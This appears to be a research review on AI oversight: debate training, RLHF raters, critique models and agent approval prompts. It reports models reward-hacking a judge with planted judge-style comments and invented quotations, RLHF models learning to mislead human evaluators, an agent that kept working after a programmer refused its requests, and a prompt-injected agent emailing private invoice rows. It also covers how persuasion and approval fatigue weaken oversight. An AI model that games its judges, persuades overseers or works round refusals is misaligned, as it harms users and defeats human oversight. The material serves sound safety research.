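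Without a critic, the judge's rewards kept rising even though the solutions got worse after some early improvement. The model learned to insert comments written as if by the judge, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solutions did not deteriorate in the same way. Their best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model with the right answers.

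The two-point gain is small. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy did not fall as training continued, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop.

They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fifty words. This made one round of criticism less effective, but the judge did better when the solution's author could answer the critic. This suggests that a longer debate can partly make up for a weaker judge. However, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the author had misread the question, and the author replied with capital letters and accusations.

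Even with the stronger judge, a critic with no length limit wrote longer and longer criticisms and won nearly every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers had to impose a limit of 150 words or less, which also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some such way. Instructions were not enough to restrain the critics. Some were told to confirm correct solutions but learned to attack them anyway, because that earned the reward.

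Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Debate can therefore improve the debaters' answers while making the judge's verdicts less reliable. That may be acceptable to a developer who only wants good answers, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether the judge has been corrected, because more of the answers she gives up will have been right.

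In a final test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic using the right answers, and it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. But when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, possibly because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or erratic.

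## Collecting human feedback before and after an explanation

Debate training needs a judge, and Kenton and colleagues used a small AI model. Developers also train language models on people's judgments, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of the model's outputs, or say which of two they prefer. The developers use these responses to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate any output. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. People therefore don't have to rate each of the vast number of outputs that training requires.

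If raters tend to make a certain mistake, the reward model learns to predict it, and the language model can get a higher score by causing it. One way to cause mistakes is to give convincing reasons for wrong answers. So when an output comes with an explanation, the developers have to decide whether to record the rater's judgment before she reads the explanation, after, or both.

### The case for each judgment

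*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the later judgment would be better. Someone asks for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "safedir". ChatGPT's solution checks whether the file's path starts with the folder's name, and a rater might well approve it. The rater then reads in a second model's critique that an attacker could get round the check by giving another folder a similar name. The rater can confirm this at once, because a path that starts with "/safedir2" also starts with "/safedir". If developers kept only the first rating, they would be rewarding insecure code.

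When raters judge an answer before reading the model's explanation, the model can't make their judgment more favorable by writing a better explanation. Raters who haven't all read the same explanation are also less likely to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote removes more of their errors. But an answer can still persuade raters by sounding authoritative, even without an explanation.

Collecting both judgments lets developers see what the explanation changed. By comparing the two, Cohen and colleagues found that explanations had raised students' confidence but not their accuracy. Asking twice takes longer, and some raters may cling to their first judgment, though that isn't always bad. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to decide before seeing it.

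### Why approval after an explanation rewards persuasion

Suppose 70 of a model's 100 outputs are right. Raters who see no explanation approve 90% of the right outputs and 30% of the wrong ones. They approve 63 right outputs and 9 wrong ones, so the approval rate is 72%, and 12.5% of the approved outputs are wrong.

Suppose the model adds explanations that lift approval of wrong outputs to 70%. Raters approve 21 wrong outputs instead of 9. Overall approval rises to 84% although the outputs are no better, and 25% of the approved outputs are wrong. The table compares this with two other changes. Raters approve 90% of right outputs in every row.

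| | Outputs that are right | Approval of wrong outputs | Overall approval | Wrong share of approved outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 30% | 72% | 12.5% |
| Explanations that make wrong outputs convincing | 70% | 70% | 84% | 25% |
| Explanations that help raters find errors | 70% | 10% | 66% | 4.5% |
| Better outputs, no explanation | 90% | 30% | 84% | 3.6% |

The model would have to correct two-thirds of its wrong outputs to reach 84% without persuasion. Persuading raters and correcting outputs earn the same reward, so training will tend to favour whichever is easier to learn. Explanations that help raters find errors lower approval by six points, even though the outputs raters then approve are much more reliable. A developer who rewards approval after the explanation is therefore training the model not to give such explanations. Rewarding approval before the explanation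 would give 72% in each of the first three rows, so the model would gain nothing by either persuading people or helping them.

The reward for persuasion is the share of outputs that are wrong multiplied by how much explanations raise approval of them, here 0.3 × 40 = 12 points. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same explanations would add only 2 points. The incentive is therefore strongest on hard questions, where the model is wrong more often and raters are least able to check an explanation.

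### Training that made wrong outputs more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in human evaluators. They trained one small model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the passage questions, they tried one reward model that predicted people's judgments of similar arguments and another that predicted the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

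They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, who could read the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, and they had ten minutes for each and could run them. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments, and nobody told them whether an output came from before or after the training.

| | Rise in approval | Approval of wrong outputs | Evaluators' error rate |
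|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward from judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passage questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The outputs were hardly more often correct after training. The evaluators hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the passage questions before and after training and spent slightly longer on the later programs. After training, the question-answering model's arguments for wrong answers contained more convincing made-up evidence and fewer contradictions. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, a wrong program written after training passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. A wrong program written for the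 same problem before training passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear structure made the error easy for evaluators to find.

The programs came without explanations, so recording judgments before an explanation would not have protected these evaluators. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models by rewarding true correctness, the models gave more correct outputs, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

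Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that Wen and colleagues' code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward model was never given the passages, so it couldn't score answers for correctness. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the language model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

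They then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. The missing text can't fully explain the earlier result. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed low, but the reward still didn't rise while accuracy fell. They also found that about 30% of the programming problems were missing part of their text, and they suggest that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

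A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that cutting off long texts is common in practice, though perhaps not at the richest companies. They withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long article.

The human evaluators did have the passages, so the criticism doesn't affect the finding that they approved many more wrong answers after the training. It does undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this result. In the original set-up, the reward couldn't depend much on the truth, and a model learned to be convincing instead. Once the model and the reward model could use the passage, accuracy was better rewarded. How often real training resembles the original set-up depends on how often raters can check what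 they rate. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives some further evidence. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace scenario, the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language the study measured, including unverified claims and "paltering", or misleading people with true statements.

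### Critiques that find real errors

An explanation can also argue against approving an output. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to point out flaws in summaries. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the summary should have mentioned the video game setting. A rater could check this, because the story ends by naming its king as "Minecraft Steve". People found about 50% more flaws when they had such critiques. The researchers also had people write deliberately misleading summaries, and raters who had critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often.

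Those models may have detected flaws that they did not report. Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model could tell good answers from bad ones with how well it could describe the flaws in the bad ones. They found no clear sign that the gap between these two abilities was smaller in larger models.

McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one, so the researchers knew which bugs a reviewer should find. They then trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques. It caught many more of the inserted bugs than other contractors, who typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated "flawless", so people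 rating without help can miss many errors.

CriticGPT also sometimes invented bugs, and a rater who believed one was real would reject good code. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and invented fewer. They often deleted its comments, so they were not simply accepting what it wrote.

A critic trained on people's ratings can learn to persuade the raters, as the critics in the debate-training experiments learned to persuade their judge. The inserted bugs reduce this danger because a rater who knows where the bug is can see whether a critique found it. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed with one another more about critiques when they had a description of the bug.

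Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which kind of help is best for checking the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the humans were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the human ratings for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

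The researchers then gave raters different parts of the AI's work on the difficult sentences. Showing them its explanation, verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much. When they saw only search results and quotations from sources, they did better where the AI was right without doing worse where it was wrong, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. This fits the LSAT result and the study of documents. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

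As the raters gained practice, the quotations stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made their ratings worse. A company that tests its raters once and then keeps the same form of help for years could therefore harm their judgment.

### Workers who justify and reconsider

Before language models could write useful critiques, researchers had people criticise one another. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to decide whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a place. The rules were tricky. For example, a national politician counted as having lived in her country, but someone who worked in a city did not count as having lived there. Workers gave an answer, justified it, read an argument for the opposite answer, and could then change their answer.

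Workers who only answered were right 59% of the time, and workers who went through all the steps were right 71% of the time. Workers who had to justify their answers were already right 66% of the time before they read an opposing argument, which is more than half of the difference. Requiring a reason may have made them think harder, though the researchers can't rule out that different kinds of people completed the longer task.

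In an early prototype, almost as many workers gave up a right answer after reading an argument as corrected a wrong one. Later, the researchers wrote some arguments themselves. Workers changed their answers 46% of the time after reading these, compared with 20% after reading other workers' arguments, but the share of changes that led to the right answer was no higher. So a change of mind after reading a researcher's argument was no better evidence that the first answer had been wrong.

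Workers who wrote more complex justifications, as measured by a readability formula, gained more from reconsidering, and their accuracy rose from 63% to 78%. Drapeau and colleagues picked out these workers after the experiment, and the formula may not identify good judges on other tasks.

In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) replaced the single opposing argument with a live conversation. They recorded everyone's answers first, then paired workers who disagreed. On the sentence task, accuracy rose by 16.7 points, compared with 6.8 when workers read one prepared argument. On a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers, the accuracy of 12 workers rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. Neither partner had an assigned side, and on the word puzzle both earned more for right answers. These workers therefore had far less reason to mislead each other than an AI system has when it is rewarded for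 approval.

Chen and colleagues also read the conversations to find out why workers had changed their answers. On the sentence task, 79% of the changes came from being convinced by an argument, 18% from learning a rule of the task and 3% from agreeing on what a concept meant. When a worker cites a rule she had overlooked, somebody else can check the error, but the category "convinced by an argument" doesn't distinguish correction from other persuasion. The researchers then gave workers new questions to answer alone, much like transfer questions. Workers who had taken part in discussions were right 73.9% of the time, against 66.7% for those who had done neither kind of arguing, a difference that could be due to chance.

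Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) point out that earlier work of this kind assumed people can resolve every disagreement. That assumption is reasonable when people judge a sentence by written rules, but raters of AI outputs also judge tone, taste and fairness, and it is unclear whether a preference about these can be mistaken.

### Raters anchored by suggestions

On such subjective tasks, a suggestion can change the ratings even when raters notice no argument for it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label quotations from community conversations, most of them about health and vaccination. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Without help, majorities chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested. When raters saw the suggestions, majorities chose 81–87% of them.

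The raters felt more confident with suggestions but did not work faster. They also did not fail simple comprehension checks more often, so those checks would not have revealed the influence. Agreement among raters would also have been misleading, because all five agreed on 8% of the suggested labels when working without help and on 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted.

These labels can make the model look better than it is. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels against the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and extra labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked without help and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels had not changed. A researcher could also draw different conclusions about the community depending on which human labels they used. Raters without suggestions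 found that 4 of 200 quotations mentioned basing vaccination decisions on data, and raters with suggestions found 19.

The task allows more than one reasonable reading, so nobody can say which set of labels is right. GPT-4 may have noticed things that hurried raters missed. But the experiment shows that a person's approval of a label is poor evidence that she would have chosen it on her own. Detailed reasons may make people even more likely to approve labels they wouldn't have chosen, as the 2026 study of news labels suggested.

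### A way to collect both judgments

These results suggest a procedure for developers who want to use explanations without simply rewarding persuasion:

1. Show the rater the output without its explanation. Record her rating, her confidence and a short reason.
2. Show her the explanation, preferably with evidence or a critique that she can check, and record her rating again.
3. If she changes it, ask what was wrong with the first rating and which passage, calculation or test shows this.
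4. Mix in some outputs that experts already know to be right or wrong, and count the helpful and harmful switches.
5. Choose some raters at random who never see explanations, and use their ratings to evaluate the model.

Without an answer key, a developer sees only the approval rate and can mistake a drop in accuracy for an improvement. In the example with persuasive explanations, raters first judge 84 of 100 outputs correctly, approving 63 right ones and rejecting 21 wrong ones. After the explanations, they judge only 72 correctly, even though their approval rate rises from 72% to 84%.

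Developers can use the same audit to decide whether to base the reward on the rating given before or after the explanation. By the switching formula, when raters are initially right 84% of the time, explanations make their ratings more accurate only if raters are more than 5.25 times as likely to give up a wrong rating as a right one. If the audit shows a lower ratio, developers should use the earlier rating. They also need to repeat the audit during training, because a model that learns from the ratings will change its explanations.

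A small audit can detect only large effects. If one group of raters sees explanations and another doesn't, about two dozen wrong outputs per group would usually be enough to detect a rise in approval of those outputs from 30% to 70%, but detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take about 350 per group. The results also depend on which errors the audit uses. McAleese and colleagues found that bugs inserted by contractors were harder to spot, and on average more serious, than natural bugs that raters had already caught. A model may also defend an inserted mistake less skilfully than one of its own, so the audit should include some of the model's own errors, identified by experts working without a time limit.

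Raters who haven't seen the explanations are most useful when there is no answer key. If their ratings differ from those of people who read the explanations, the explanations have influenced the result, although the difference doesn't show who judged better. Using only the unexposed raters' ratings to evaluate the model also keeps its explanations from raising its score, the way GPT-4's suggestions raised GPT-4's.

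The reasons raters give for changing their judgments are less reliable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped people's recorded preferences and found that they often failed to notice, as did AI judges. Someone who accepts a choice she never made could sincerely explain why she made it, so developers should check a logged reason against the output rather than treat it as a record of what changed the rater's mind.

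Collecting all this for every rating would take a lot of workers' time. In Cicero, each discussion took an average of 225 seconds of a worker's time, compared with 14 seconds for reading one prepared argument and reconsidering. Developers could instead collect both judgments on a random sample that includes more of the difficult questions, where wrong outputs are most common and persuasion raises ratings the most.

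## AI systems that explain before asking for approval

AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, ask a person to approve actions such as deleting a folder or emailing a file, and often give a reason. An approved action takes effect at once, and the person may be unable to undo it. By contrast, a rater who approves a bad answer adds one wrong label to a dataset, and other raters can still outvote her.

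When an AI agent explains an action before asking for approval, it argues for the action, and usually nobody argues against it. The person may have no earlier judgment for the explanation to change. For example, she may never have thought about a folder until the agent asked to delete it. Researchers then can't count how often explanations change people's minds, but they can compare how often people approve harmless actions with how often they approve harmful ones.

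A harmful action can look harmless to someone who sees only the latest step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send her auditor only the totals. Because of instructions planted in one document, the agent fills a file called report.csv with complete rows from the invoices instead of totals. Its next request is for permission to email that file to the auditor. It could truthfully point out that she has approved this auditor and asked for a report. If she accepts that reason, the auditor receives the invoice rows she wanted to keep private.

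A refusal doesn't always stop an agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent stopped asking but carried on another way, and the programmer couldn't tell whether it was still working within the limits behind those refusals.

### Weighing the two approval rates

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 10 are harmful. Without explanations, a person approves 80% of the harmless actions and 30% of the harmful ones. With explanations, she approves 95% and 60%.

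| | Harmless actions approved | Harmful actions approved | Harmful share of approved actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 4.0% |
| With explanation | 85.5 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 6.6% |

If each harmless action is worth 1 and each harmful one does C units of harm, the explanations add 13.5 − 3C, which is positive only when C is less than 4.5. Wrongly deleting a file that has a backup might do less harm than that, but sending customers' data to a stranger would do far more.

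More generally, explanations that raise both rates stop paying when a harmful action costs

(1 − h)/h × g/b

where h is the share of proposed actions that are harmful, g is the rise in approval of harmless actions and b is the rise in approval of harmful ones. Here that is 9 × 0.15/0.30 = 4.5. If only 1 action in 100 were harmful, the limit would be 49.5, so explanations are easier to justify when they come from a reliable agent. But people also tend to give more access to an agent they trust, and its mistakes can then cost more.

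### When people check an explanation

Explanations would do less harm if people checked them. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, though not always consciously. Applied to approvals, this means roughly that a person will check a request if

p × d × L > k

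where p is how likely she thinks it is that the action is harmful, d is the chance that checking would reveal the harm, L is what she would lose if the action went ahead, and k is the effort of checking.

Suppose she thinks one action in ten is harmful, expects to catch 80% of those by checking, and would lose 4.5 times the value of a harmless action on each one she missed. Checking a request is then worth 0.36 of a harmless action. After hundreds of harmless requests, she may think that only one in a thousand is harmful, which makes checking worth 0.0036. A convincing explanation can have a similar effect immediately, because it lowers p, her estimate of the chance that the action is harmful, and so gives her less reason to check the explanation itself.

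Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Participants had to identify the true exit among four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so these participants could find the error by following the line.

Seeing the path did not change how often people accepted wrong suggestions on small and medium mazes, but on the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw it accepted fewer. Solving a maze that large alone takes a lot of effort, so following the path saves more effort than it does on a smaller maze. In further experiments, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when right answers earned them more money.

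But every wrong explanation in the mazes contained a visible mistake. An agent can leave the mistake out of its explanation, as in the invoice example, and then d is low however carefully she reads.

Many people hardly read explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants predicted which students would drop out of university. They spent a median of 5.9 seconds on their final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% missed it.

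On that question, however, the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on suggestions they already agreed with, and those who decided quickly were no less accurate. Skipping the explanation was often a sensible way to save effort. A person who gets an approval request may have no first choice of her own, and so no disagreement to make her slow down as these participants did.

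### Approval fatigue

Programmers who use coding agents may see hundreds of permission prompts in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about its own coding agent, describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the actions are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one clearly dangerous command appeared in place of the normal prompt, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment with none of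 their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual.

Users are much more critical of plans and reject 39% of those that Claude presents for approval. One explanation, from the cost-benefit account, is that a person who reads a plan can catch problems with many actions at once. People may also reject a plan just to ask for a change. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for one decision about a whole plan instead of prompting at every step. This should reduce fatigue, but a person who approves a plan to "send the auditor a report" still hasn't seen what the report will contain.

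Salerno and colleagues also surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Asked about the reasoning that agents display, 42.1% said they sometimes skipped it or stopped reading early because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much information. A longer explanation may therefore persuade people just by being there, even if fewer of them read it.

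Even an attentive user can't judge a request for approval if the prompt leaves out the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompts showed commands but not their effects on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

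People approve unwanted actions even in short sessions with clear prompts, so fatigue isn't the only problem. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action after reading a plain description that didn't argue for approval. They approved 40.3% of the extra actions and took about eight seconds per decision.

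Some of those approvals may have been reasonable. Most people let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many users might welcome. About a third approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, which is harder to defend.

### Empty reasons

People who don't read a reason closely may still respond to the fact that somebody gave one. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) studied this at a university photocopier in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. Researchers asked people to let them go first and gave no reason, an empty one ("because I have to make copies") or a real one (they were in a rush). The favour counted as small if the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the researcher had more.

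| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% agreed | 93% agreed | 94% agreed |
| Big favour | 24% agreed | 24% agreed | 42% agreed |

An empty reason worked as well as a real one when the favour was small, but had no effect when the favour was big. This fits the cost-benefit account, since listening closely is more worthwhile when the favour is bigger. But only 120 people took part, or about 20 for each combination of reason and favour size.

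The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) reports that the paper has more than 1,500 citations but that replications were hard to find. Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication that also used requests at photocopiers, found that people's willingness to agree depended on the kind of reason they heard. They must have been listening to some extent, so the conclusion that any reason will do is too strong.

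To a tired user, each permission prompt probably seems more like a small favour than a big one. An agent might therefore get a harmful action approved by giving a reason such as "this step is needed to complete the task", if the action also looks minor. Neither Anthropic's test nor Yan's experiment varied the reasons the agent gave, so they can't show how much an empty reason would increase the chance of approval.

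### Evidence that a person can check

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did vary the reasons, although their participants judged answers rather than actions. They showed 308 people a language model's answers to difficult factual questions, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. People accepted both right and wrong answers more often when they saw an explanation. When they saw only sources, they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than when they saw neither.

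Hossain and colleagues tested approval screens for agents by asking 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of them harmful. The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. The fullest, which they call a ledger, quoted the user's original instructions, showed the exact action, and described the combined effect of that action and the agent's earlier steps. In the invoice example, a sentence above the buttons stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. People could open the records behind that sentence, but the screen didn't tell them whether the action broke the rules.

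The table shows how these changes affected the two approval rates. The last column is calculated assuming that one proposed action in ten is harmful, with wrong answers counted as harmful actions. The last row is for an automatic monitor that can block actions without asking anyone, so its rates are the shares of harmless tasks completed and harmful actions carried out.

| Change | Study | Harmless or right | Harmful or wrong | Pays if a harmful action costs |
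|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an explanation to an answer | Kim and colleagues | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% | less than 21.5 |
| Replace the explanation with sources | Kim and colleagues | 78.2% → 73.4% | 82.8% → 68.2% | more than 3.0 |
| Replace a simple prompt with the ledger | Hossain and colleagues | 91.7% → 85.8% | 55.0% → 24.2% | more than 1.7 |
| Add a monitor that blocks actions | Hossain and colleagues | 86.7% → 83.3% | 43.3% → 5.0% | more than 0.8 |

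Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, which is why participants accepted wrong answers so often. The sources were real and mostly accurate, and an agent might choose less helpful ones. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source.

Some of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three explanations were contradictory, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those questions may have differed in other ways. Training a model for approval can remove such clues, as it did with Wen and colleagues' question-answering model.

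Most of the ledger's advantage came from the extra information. A plain log with the same facts in chronological order lowered approval of harmful actions to 32.5%, and the further drop to 24.2% with the ledger could be due to chance. People also spent about twice as long on the ledger as on the simple prompt, a median of 33 seconds against 16, which would add nearly an hour over 200 prompts. They are unlikely to spend that long on every prompt, so such a screen makes most sense for the few actions that could do serious damage.

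### The person's own view and the case against

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can help people reject wrong advice, but Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which such measures also made people less likely to accept correct advice. A person who will be asked for approval could instead record her view before the agent starts work.

In Yan's experiment, another group set rules for the agent by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the agent then asked, they approved 66.8% of the extra actions, compared with 40.3% in the group without rules. Overall, about 60% of the extra actions went ahead.

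Yan did not assign everyone to these groups at random, and people with rules saw only the requests that their rules sent to them, so the rules may not have caused the difference. Still, the rules didn't protect people as much as one might hope. The ledger makes better use of a person's earlier view because it shows her own instructions to her when she decides.

She could also see the strongest case against the action. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, studied when this helps. In each of 30 rounds, doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and made a final decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

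The researchers then gave people arguments against the AI's advice when their trust was high, and arguments for it when their trust was low. This cut the two kinds of error by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Making people pause reduced acceptance of wrong advice but didn't stop them from rejecting correct advice.

This method requires a measure of how much a person trusts the AI. The participants reported their trust after each decision, but Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably infer it from behaviour. A developer who wanted more approvals could misuse such a measure to decide when to apply more persuasion. An agent rewarded for approvals also has an incentive to write a weak case against its own proposal, so a separate system should write that case.

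### A reviewer who hasn't seen the explanation

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that works from its own record of what the agent did and never reads the agent's account, so the agent can't persuade it. The monitor caught 107 of 120 forbidden actions and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless ones. When it could block actions, one agent carried out forbidden actions in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52. The agents ran on small, older models, and the monitor needs a complete record. When part of the record was missing and the monitor blocked whatever it couldn't assess, the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks fell to 76.7%.

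Yan tested a language model as a reviewer that referred doubtful actions to the user. The model was given the task and a neutral description of each action, but none of the agent's dialogue. It allowed 8 of the 11 actions that the task required, and referred the other three to the user along with all seven extra actions. Users then approved 46.1% of the extra actions, slightly more than in the group that decided on every action. The prompts described the actions in the same way for both groups, so users didn't learn why the reviewer had referred an action. If the reviewer had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the extra actions but also 27% of the required ones.

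In Anthropic's test, its automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The human testers refused only six that the reviewer would have allowed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. Anthropic published these results to justify making its reviewer the default, but gave no matching figure for how often the reviewer blocked harmless commands in the test, so readers can't calculate how much work was lost in exchange for the extra safety.

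An automatic reviewer also can't know everything the user knows, such as that a folder holds the only copy of her photographs. But people may neglect such knowledge once they see an AI's reasons, according to *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025). Before showing her the agent's reasons, an approval screen could ask whether she needs to keep anything in the folder.
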